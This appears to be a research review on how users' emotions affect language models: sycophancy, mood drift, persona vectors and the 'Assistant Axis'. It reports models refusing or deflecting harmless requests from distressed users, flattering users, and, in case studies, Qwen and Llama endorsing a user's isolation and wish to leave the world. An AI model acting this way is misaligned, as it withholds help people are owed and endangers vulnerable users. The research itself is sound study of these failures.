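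Shi and colleagues also put sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks before or after questions. In all six versions of the models they tested, the remarks slightly reduced sycophancy, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. But the models had to choose between fixed answers in this test, so they couldn't decline to give an opinion. They also chose the sycophantic answer more than 85% of the time under every condition, which left little room for the remarks to increase sycophancy.

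Shi and colleagues trained Llama to be warm in emotional conversations, firm when users sought agreement, and direct on factual questions. This raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to 9.6%, while training it to be warm everywhere left the share at 3.7%. The improvement is small, but the model did not become cold to people who needed comfort.

### Did post-training reduce mirroring?

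Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Claude's emotion readings before and after post-training, using the same vectors for both versions. In one prompt, a user tells Claude that it is basically perfect and the wisest AI they have ever encountered. At the colon after "Assistant", post-training had lowered the readings for "jubilant" and "ecstatic" and raised those for "brooding" and "gloomy". The earlier version replied that it was flattered but not perfect, while the later one said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. Sofroniew and colleagues see this as consistent with training the model not to mirror the user's flattery.

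In another prompt, a user says they have stopped talking to most people because only Claude really listens, and invites Claude to approve. Post-training lowered "delighted" and "smug" and raised "listless" and "sullen", while "loving" stayed high. Both replies expressed concern, but the one from before post-training also mentioned maintaining a special connection, and the one from after it called the isolation a warning sign.

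If post-training had specifically reduced mirroring, the readings should have changed differently for emotional users than for neutral ones. For each emotion *e*, we can measure this by subtracting the change on neutral prompts:

*M*(*e*) = [after(*e*, praise) − before(*e*, praise)] − [after(*e*, neutral) − before(*e*, neutral)]

Less mirroring of an excited user would give a clearly negative value for "excited". Sofroniew and colleagues don't report this value, but they found a correlation of 0.90 between the changes on neutral and emotionally challenging prompts. They conclude that post-training changed the readings consistently, regardless of context. Less mirroring is therefore not needed to explain most of the change, since Claude's readings became gloomier and less exuberant even when users asked ordinary questions.

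The results from the isolation prompt also suggest a general shift toward subdued emotions rather than a reduction in mirroring. A more listless assistant is further from the mood of a user who flatters it but closer to the mood of a lonely user. A general shift would produce both results, whereas an explanation based on reduced mirroring would still need to account for the assistant's move toward the lonely user's mood.

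Mirroring may still have decreased somewhat. The changes were somewhat larger on the challenging prompts, and a correlation would miss this because it compares the shape of two patterns and ignores their size. Averaging over many prompts could also hide a specific effect on flattery. Even a general reduction in excitement could make Claude less sycophantic, since adding the "happy" vector makes it more so. But that would support the tone route without showing that Claude had previously caught its users' excitement.

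### Distress that costs the user an answer

Recognised distress doesn't always lead to replies that please the user. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) added first-person statements of distress to requests without changing what the user was asking for. One model then failed to answer harmless requests slightly more often, and another failed about four times as often. Some replies offered reassurance and ignored the question. The models' activations on harmless requests also shifted toward a pattern linked to refusal.

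Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that emotional remarks reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on medical reasoning from 43% to 29%, partly because the model sometimes directed users to crisis services instead of answering.

A desire to please can't explain these failures, because a frightened person who needs a medical answer is unlikely to be pleased when they don't get one. The failures more closely resemble the replies that took no position on a distressed user's opinion. In both cases, signs of distress make the model more cautious, and it offers comfort instead of a substantive answer. However, the models may be reacting to alarming words without attributing the distress to the user, which an attribution test could check.

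### Comfort without agreement

If warmth inevitably softened judgement, the most comforting replies would also be the most likely to endorse the user's account of events. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether they are. They had GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, once with no role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models rated each reply on nine behaviours, which fell into three groups:

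- **Soothe:** calling the user's feelings understandable, calming them and affirming their worth.
- **Reframe:** offering another interpretation, explaining the reaction or gently questioning the user's moral judgement.
- **Endorse:** agreeing with the user about what caused the problem or who was to blame, or intensifying the emotion.

Soothing and endorsing were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. The roles show this more concretely. Compared with replies given in no role, in standard deviations:

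| Role | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The model comforted users more and agreed with them less in the role of a therapist than in the role of a friend. As a friend, it endorsed users more mainly because it accepted their interpretations and moral judgements, not because it used more emotional language. A therapist might tell the lonely wedding guest that the evening sounds painful, then ask how the guest's friend may have seen it.

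This is evidence against a simple tone route, although the ratings describe the text and not the model's activations. It also fits the idea that a model's response depends on what the user seems to want. Posts in which people vented received more endorsement than posts in which they asked for advice, even after Chi and colleagues adjusted for how negative the posts were, so a message's apparent purpose seems to matter as well as its emotion.

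Ordinary raters, by majority vote, detected only 60% of the endorsing behaviours that two clinically trained raters both identified, and they judged the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful. Even the trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement, partly because it is sometimes right to agree that a user was treated badly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people view excitement in a sycophantic assistant positively, unlike obsequiousness. Developers who train on such ratings could unintentionally reward sycophancy, whether it comes from responding to a recognised emotion or from a shift in the model's own.

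### Which route the evidence supports

The recognition route has better support for sad, lonely and distressed users. Their moods lead models to avoid taking a position more than to agree, and models can be very comforting without endorsing what the user believes. The work on assumptions suggests how recognition leads models to withhold criticism, though it can't exclude an effect through tone. Interventions have shown that the tone route can make Claude sycophantic, and it is a plausible explanation for why models agree with happy users. No study has shown that it explains how a user's distress ordinarily affects models.

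An inexpensive experiment could provide better evidence without access to activations. In each prompt, a sad or neutral user would describe the same conflict, attribute the behaviour in it to themselves or to a stranger, and ask for a verdict. If sadness softened only the verdicts about the user, the model would be protecting the user's feelings. If it softened the verdicts about strangers equally, a general change in tone would be more likely.

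The decisive experiment would hold the assistant's tone fixed in a model with readable activations. Let *w* be a present-speaker direction for warmth, and let *t* be the reading along it in replies to a neutral user. While the model replies to a sad user, the researcher would set the reading to *t* at each token:

*h*′ = *h* + ((*t* − *h*·*w*) / (*w*·*w*)) *w*

Ogasawara and colleagues use a similar operation, which sets the strength of a trait instead of shifting the activations by a fixed amount. The present-speaker vectors are nearly at right angles to the other-speaker ones, at least in Claude, so adjusting them should leave the representation of the user's sadness mostly intact. The researcher would repeat the procedure for "happy" and "calm", and use random directions as a control.

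Suppose the model withholds 30% of its critical verdicts from neutral users and 45% from sad ones. If it still withheld 43% from sad users when its tone was held fixed, only two of the 15 percentage points between the groups would depend on tone. Developers could then leave the model's warmth alone and train it to give distressed users the same verdicts as everyone else. If it instead withheld 32%, warmth would account for 13 of the 15 points, and developers would need to train the model to disagree while remaining warm.

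## Mood drift over long conversations

Most of the sycophancy experiments looked at one reply at a time. But someone who is lonely or grieving may talk to a chatbot for hours, and the emotional tone of its replies can gradually change, which is called mood drift. Suppose a user writes 30 messages about a divorce, and the model's first reply is warm and practical but its last is bleak. The model may have stored a mood that darkened along the way, stopped playing its usual character, or just continued a text that had become bleaker. In each case, the user's sadness may or may not be the cause.

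### A search for a lasting mood

The emotion vectors in Claude don't record a lasting mood, so Sofroniew and colleagues tried to train a probe to detect a speaker's emotion at every token, even where the emotion was irrelevant to the words. This is the same probe that could often identify emotions a character was hiding. Each training dialogue began with a description of a character's emotional state, and the researchers varied how that state related to what the character then said. They tested the probe on a held-out 10% of the data, where guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

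| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 0.713 |
| Hides the emotion | 0.760 |
| Discusses a neutral topic without expressing it | 0.386 |
| Writes a story without expressing it | 0.760 |
| Discusses other people without expressing it | 0.826 |

The neutral topic is the fairest test because it offers fewer clues to the character's emotion. On other topics, a sad character may pick out sad facts about other people or give a story a sad ending, so the words could reveal the emotion even when the character doesn't express it. Accuracy on the neutral topic was only about half as high, but still well above chance. If the opening description was still in the text, though, the model could have used it.

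The probe also failed on ordinary documents, where its readings were again very low, and this is stronger evidence against a stored mood of this kind. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that if Claude does store a character's mood, it either uses a form that a simple weighted sum can't read or leaves the information at earlier tokens and retrieves it when needed.

### A steady tone without a stored mood

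A model retrieves information from earlier tokens through attention. Each token has a key, which later tokens can search for, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. A later token *t* computes a query *q*, compares it with every available key *k*, and receives a weighted average of the values *v*:

*o*ₜ = Σᵢ *w*ₜᵢ *v*ᵢ, where *w*ₜᵢ = exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in each key, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose that for one token in a reply, the weights are 0.3 on the user's message about the divorce, 0.3 on an earlier sympathetic reply and 0.4 on neutral text. Most of what the model retrieves then concerns the divorce. At the next token, it repeats the comparison and gets a similar result. The tone stays steady because the model keeps rereading the same text, much as a person might sound sad throughout an answer if they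 reread a sad letter before writing each sentence. This may also explain why *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* could still detect users' emotions hundreds of tokens into a reply.

Rereading can also make a tone more extreme, because the model's own replies become part of the text it rereads. A simple equation shows how:

*x*ₜ = *c* + *a* *u*ₜ + *b* *x*ₜ₋₁

*x*ₜ is the sadness of the reply at turn *t*, and *u*ₜ is the sadness of the user's message just before it. The number *a* is how much of the user's sadness carries over into the reply, *b* is how much carries over from the model's previous reply, and *c* covers everything else, such as bad news or a frustrating task.

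Suppose the user's sadness stays at 1, *c* is 0, *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.6. The first three replies have sadness scores of 0.30, 0.48 and 0.59, and later scores level off at 0.75, two and a half times the first. Without the effect of the model's own earlier replies, the score would stay at 0.30.

In this example, contagion starts the drift and the model's own words increase it. But if *a* were 0 and *c* were 0.3, the replies would follow the same curve without any contagion. A worsening tone is therefore not enough to show that a model has caught the user's mood.

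### Frustration without a frustrated user

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, found drift of this kind in Google's Gemma and Gemini models. They gave nine models a range of tasks and rejected the models' answers over several turns. In the longest version, the model got an unsolvable number puzzle, and the user told it seven times that its answer was wrong. Another model rated the most negative expression in each reply on a scale from 0 to 10.

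Gemma-3-27B's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, where 5 or more indicates strong negative emotion. Some of its replies ended in capital letters, broken sentences and rows of crying emojis. Scores of 5 or more appeared in over 70% of its eight-turn conversations, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

The user in this version only made neutral remarks such as "No, that's not right." There was no distress for Gemma to catch, so something else must have caused the drift. Soligo and colleagues changed parts of the conversation to find out what:

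| Conversation about an impossible puzzle | Average frustration | Share scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rejections | Rises from 1.5 to 5.5 | 70% to 80% |
| "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejections | Stays at about 1.7 | Almost none |
| Rejections, with the model's earlier replies hidden | Rises from 1.7 to 3.4 | About 14% |
| Rejections, with the whole history pasted into one user message | Reaches 5.7 | 77% |

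Frustration stayed flat when the user just told the model to continue, so being stuck on the puzzle wasn't enough to raise it. Rejection raised average frustration by 4.0 points when the model's earlier replies were visible and by 1.7 points when they were hidden. However, hiding the replies removed the failed attempts as well as the frustrated tone. Replacing each reply with a calm account of the same attempt would show how much the tone alone contributed.

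Pasting the history into one message hardly changed the result. The model had not written the replies turn by turn in this case, so any mood that depended on writing them that way would have been absent. This supports the idea that the drift came from the text.

Some of the other tests used angry, disappointed or sarcastic rejections, and Soligo and colleagues note that models respond more to negative emotion than to neutral criticism. But the models did not usually mirror the user's emotion. Gemma's frustrated replies consist largely of apologies and self-reproach, and in separate open-ended tests the Gemma models scored highest on fear, depression and frustration but not on anger. Contagion may still contribute. Soligo and colleagues cite earlier work in which Gemma preserved negative emotion from its input more often than other models.

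The susceptibility seems to come from post-training. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of frustration. When continuing a reply that began neutrally, the post-trained Gemma expressed high frustration in 6% of cases, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma to prefer the calm reply in each of 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles. Highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3% across all their tests. Internal readings of negative emotion also fell, so the training did not simply teach the model to hide the emotion. But when the text already contained an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of the trained model's continuations still scored 5 or more. The training was much better at preventing a spiral than at ending one, as we would expect if the model is continuing the tone of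 what it reads.

### Persona vectors

A model's tone could also change because it has begun to play a different character. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a way to measure such changes in 2025, called persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. (They are not the team that probed for users' age and education.) A researcher can extract one in four steps:

1. Write several pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other its opposite.
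2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Have another model score the replies, and keep those that clearly show the intended trait.
4. Subtract the average activations on replies with the opposite trait from the average on replies with the trait, much as for the emotion vectors.

*Persona Matters* (2026) follows this method, using five prompt variants and 20 questions for each trait. It kept only replies that scored at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the process can run automatically from an ordinary description of the trait.

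Researchers can monitor a conversation by taking a reading along the vector on each reply and watching for a trend. Comparing readings from before and after further training can reveal a change in the model's character. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration to LLM Behavioral Drift* (2026) reports that showing these readings to users helps them judge how a model's behaviour is changing.

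One of its six vectors is for empathy, but that vector would not detect contagion. It contrasts compassionate replies that reflect the user's feelings with detached replies that dismiss them, so a steady condolence and a despairing one could both score highly.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the method from traits to whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each role had five system prompts and 240 questions, giving 1,200 replies per role. The team averaged the activations over replies that expressed the role, and separately over replies in the model's default character.

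In all three models, the main line of variation ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default assistant was close to the consultant end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as:

*v* = (average activations as the default assistant) − (average activations across fully played roles)

A high reading along the axis means the model is close to its default character. Steering the models away from that character made them more likely to adopt another identity. Qwen, for example, claimed to be an economist born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose.

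The team also ran the base version of Gemma on replies written by the post-trained version and found nearly the same axes of variation. The differences between characters therefore probably come from pretraining, as the emotion vectors seem to.

### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues tested when models leave their default assistant character by having Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Each simulated user had 100 conversations with each tested model on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with coding and writing, but drifted much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

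The team then tested whether the meaning of a user's message could predict the model's position on the axis in its next reply. The message's meaning explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in that position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

This counts against a mood that builds up over the conversation. Let *p*ₜ be the model's position after user message *m*ₜ. Two simple accounts are:

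- **A mood that builds up:** *p*ₜ = *p*ₜ₋₁ + *g*(*m*ₜ)
- **A fresh response to each message:** *p*ₜ = *f*(*m*ₜ)

The results look more like the model responding afresh to each message than like each message pushing a stored state a little further. If each message pushed a stored state, it should predict the change in that state well. If the model responded afresh, the latest message should predict the model's position well but the change less well, because the change would also depend on the message before.

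But the analysis combined all four subjects, and knowing whether a message was about code or a personal crisis would predict a lot of the drift. The latest message might therefore explain much less of it within a single therapy-like conversation. The simulated users also wrote each message in response to the model's previous reply, so each message reflects how the conversation had already changed.

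Low readings tended to follow messages in which users pressed the model to reflect on itself, demanded to know what its experience was like, asked for writing in a particular voice, or disclosed something that made them emotionally vulnerable. Only the last kind necessarily involves an emotional user.

### Two vulnerable users

In one case study, a simulated user tells Qwen that they are afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. The user gradually withdraws from other people while Qwen's reading along the axis falls. Qwen promises always to listen and supports the user's idea of living off-grid. When the user says they will never talk to anyone else, Qwen promises to be with them forever. It also misses a possible allusion to suicide.

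In another, a simulated user becomes attached to Llama. Llama's early replies are cautious, but it later claims it has never interacted with anyone like this user. When the user says they want to leave the world behind, Llama endorses the idea as an escape from pain.

Qwen's replies express devotion, whereas the user is afraid and isolated. The replies resemble the excessive affection that made Claude more sycophantic under steering, so they aren't clear evidence of contagion. Llama's last reply looks more like contagion because it accepts the user's hopelessness and acts on it. But a character who approved of whatever the user proposed could have written the same reply. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring hopelessness in the reply, and Lu and colleagues measured only the model's distance from the assistant persona.

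### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues tested whether keeping a model close to its default character would prevent harmful replies. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum *τ* for the reading along the axis. It leaves the activations alone if the reading is above the minimum, and otherwise raises the reading to that level:

*h*′ = *h* − min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0) *v*

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one. Suppose *v* is (1, 0, 0) in the toy model and the minimum is 2. Activations of (0.5, 5, 1) would become (2, 5, 1), while (3, 5, 1) would stay the same.

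The team set the minimum at the 25th percentile of the readings from the role experiment, which was close to the default assistant's average. They applied it to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that assigned the model a character to get a harmful answer. The minimum did not noticeably affect performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

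The 60% figure does not include conversations with distressed users. For those, the team replayed the case studies with the same user messages but applied capping. Qwen still offered emotional support but encouraged the user to connect with other people, and Llama's reply identified the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. Real users would probably have written something different in response to these replies. Still, because the team intervened on the model's character and kept the user's words the same, the change in the replies is good evidence that leaving the assistant character contributed to the harm.

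### Whether leaving the character is contagion

The Assistant Axis measures how far a model has moved from its default character, but not which character it has moved toward. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, although the demon led to more harmful replies. Similarly, a model that answered a despairing user as a cheerful prophet could have the same low reading as one that answered as a fellow sufferer, even though only the fellow sufferer would have moved toward the user's emotion.

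The drift in philosophical discussions supports this distinction, because a user can ask what an AI experiences without being upset. The drift in therapy-like conversations also does not mean that the model had started acting like a therapist, because when Lu and colleagues steered two base models toward the assistant persona, the models were more likely to describe their job as therapy or consulting.

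Contagion can also happen without much drift. A model could write in an even tone, still as an AI assistant, that the user's situation is hopeless. In Qwen, a separate dimension ran from caregivers and counsellors to hackers and spies, which Lu and colleagues tentatively interpreted as a range from empathetic to blunt. The model could therefore become warmer or colder without moving much along the main axis.

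However, the two measures probably overlap somewhat. When Lu and colleagues mapped 240 traits instead of roles, "calm" was near the assistant's end of the main line of variation, while "mercurial" and "bitter" were near the other. A model that took on a user's panic would probably become less calm and move away from the assistant's end. Drift could also make contagion easier if the new character had less reason to stay composed.

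Combining activation capping with the transfer test would help to separate emotional contagion from drift away from the assistant character. The model would reply to sad and neutral users late in a long conversation, with and without capping. If capping greatly reduced the extra sadness in replies to sad users, this drift would be part of how the sadness spread. If the extra sadness stayed the same while the model remained in character, contagion would not depend on this kind of drift.

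### When models talk to one another

Researchers can have a model converse with a copy of itself to see how its tone changes without a different model as its partner. Ko and Geiping (2026) did this in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, using 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics in which one model argued for a position and the other against it. They compared the replies using text embeddings, which represent a passage's meaning as a list of numbers, so the results describe the models' text, not their activations.

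When a model debated its own copy, it tended to end in a characteristic region whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like. To measure whether two different models moved closer together, they calculated:

*C* = 1 − (distance between the two models' final replies when paired) / (distance between their final replies when each debated itself)

Convergence averaged 23.6% across 17 pairs. It ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way toward its partner's usual endpoint, while Claude Haiku moved about a quarter.

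The debates became friendlier as they went on. Between the first and last few turns, a judge model's average score for agreement rose from 0.279 to 0.688 and its score for positivity from 0.156 to 0.479, while negativity fell from 0.311 to 0.128. Researchers would have to subtract this trend before concluding that a user caused a chatbot's growing affection.

Ko and Geiping also measured how each model changed its partners' positivity, compared with how positive those partners were when they debated themselves:

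| Model | Its own positivity | Average change in its partners' positivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.633 | +0.131 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.485 | +0.045 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.370 | +0.051 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.208 | −0.176 |
| Nemotron | 0.176 | −0.192 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.170 | −0.206 |

The three most positive models made their partners more positive, and the other three made them less positive. This is the clearest sign of contagion in the study. The comparison resembles the transfer test, but uses a copy of the partner instead of a neutral user. The effects on negativity were smaller, ranging from −0.015 to +0.070.

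Some of the change may just be politeness. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended up exchanging praise and thanks instead of arguments. Thanking someone for praise is ordinary, but the exchange would show up as convergence in a positivity score.

A more extreme example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, which Ko and Geiping also discuss. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies, the subject moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages. One proposed explanation is that each copy matched the other's positive tone and slightly strengthened it. If every message were 10% more joyful than the last, joy would increase almost sevenfold over 20 messages. Contagion could therefore produce strong emotion even when neither party began with much.

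### Fifteen rounds of sad news

In *Large Language Models have Chain-of-Affective*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to induce a lasting mood in models from eight families. They gave the models 15 sad news stories, one at a time, and had them answer psychological questionnaires after every third story. Depression scores rose in most models until about the ninth story, levelled off, and then fell in several. Xu and colleagues call these phases accumulation, overload and defensive numbing. Aggression and fear scores changed little.

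The three phases are based on only five measurements per model, and the fall depends on the last one. The questionnaires also rely on self-reports, which Ferrara found to be a poor way to detect emotional states in smaller models.

The models had trouble retaining the long series of stories, so Xu and colleagues reconstructed each model's emotional state from its self-reports and questionnaire scores. A model told that it has been feeling depressed is likely to report depression again. The continuity may therefore come from this description in the text rather than from a mood stored in the model.

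In another experiment, the models chose one of ten headlines in each round. They tended to prefer negative news, and those that kept choosing it scored higher for depression on the questionnaires than when they had no choice. A tone can therefore also reinforce itself through the model's choice of what to read next.

Xu and colleagues also placed models that had read the sad news in groups with models that had not. When the group included different kinds of models, seven sad-news models in every dialogue influenced the tone of the one other model. When one sad-news model joined seven others, its influence was weak. But each arrangement had only 14 to 17 dialogues, and even 14 out of 14 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 77%.

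The seven sad-news models would also have written most of the text that the eighth had to read, so their success could be explained by the eighth continuing the prevailing tone. No arrangement consisted entirely of models that had not read the news, so the controversial topics alone could have made some of the conversations more negative.

### Reading both speakers turn by turn

Tracking only the assistant's tone can't show whether it is following the user's. Bollepally and colleagues included both when they compared users' messages with Llama's replies, and they call the difference emotion drift:

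*D* = (similarity of the user's message to emotion *e*) − (similarity of the reply to emotion *e*)

They calculated *D* for single exchanges, but researchers could calculate it at every turn. A falling *D* could mean that the replies were getting closer to the user's emotion or that the user had calmed down. For example, if the message scores 0.30 and the reply 0.10, *D* is 0.20. If the next message scores 0.15 and the reply still scores 0.10, *D* falls to 0.05 although the reply's tone has not changed.

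It would be better to keep the readings separate, by taking present-speaker readings on both parties' turns and other-speaker readings during the replies. Different causes of drift should then produce different patterns:

| What is happening | Sadness in the user's messages | User's sadness, read during the reply | Sadness in the assistant's tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagion | High | High | Rises after the user's |
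| Distress from repeated rejection | Low | Low | Rises |
| Drift into a devoted companion | High | High | Stays low while affection rises |
| The model loses track of the user's mood | High | Fades | May stay low |
| The assistant makes the user sad | Rises after the assistant's | Follows the user's | Rises first |

With enough conversations, researchers could use these readings to estimate *a* and *b* in the earlier equation, separating the effect of the user's tone from that of the model's previous replies. But if a conversation turns to a worsening illness, the subject could lower both the user's mood and the model's without either affecting the other. To rule this out, researchers would have to replay the conversation with the same facts and a calmer user. A second replay could keep the user's original messages and replace the model's earlier replies with neutral ones.

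The two-speaker vectors come from Claude, while the Assistant Axis comes from open models. A practical next step would be to build the two-speaker vectors for Qwen or Llama and run them on the conversations that Lu and colleagues published. One of these is the conversation where Llama endorsed the user's wish and failed to treat the user's words as an emergency. If the other-speaker reading for despair faded before Llama's final reply, developers would need to help the model keep track of the user's state. If the reading was still high, Llama had represented the despair and endorsed the wish anyway, and developers would need to change how the model responds to despair.
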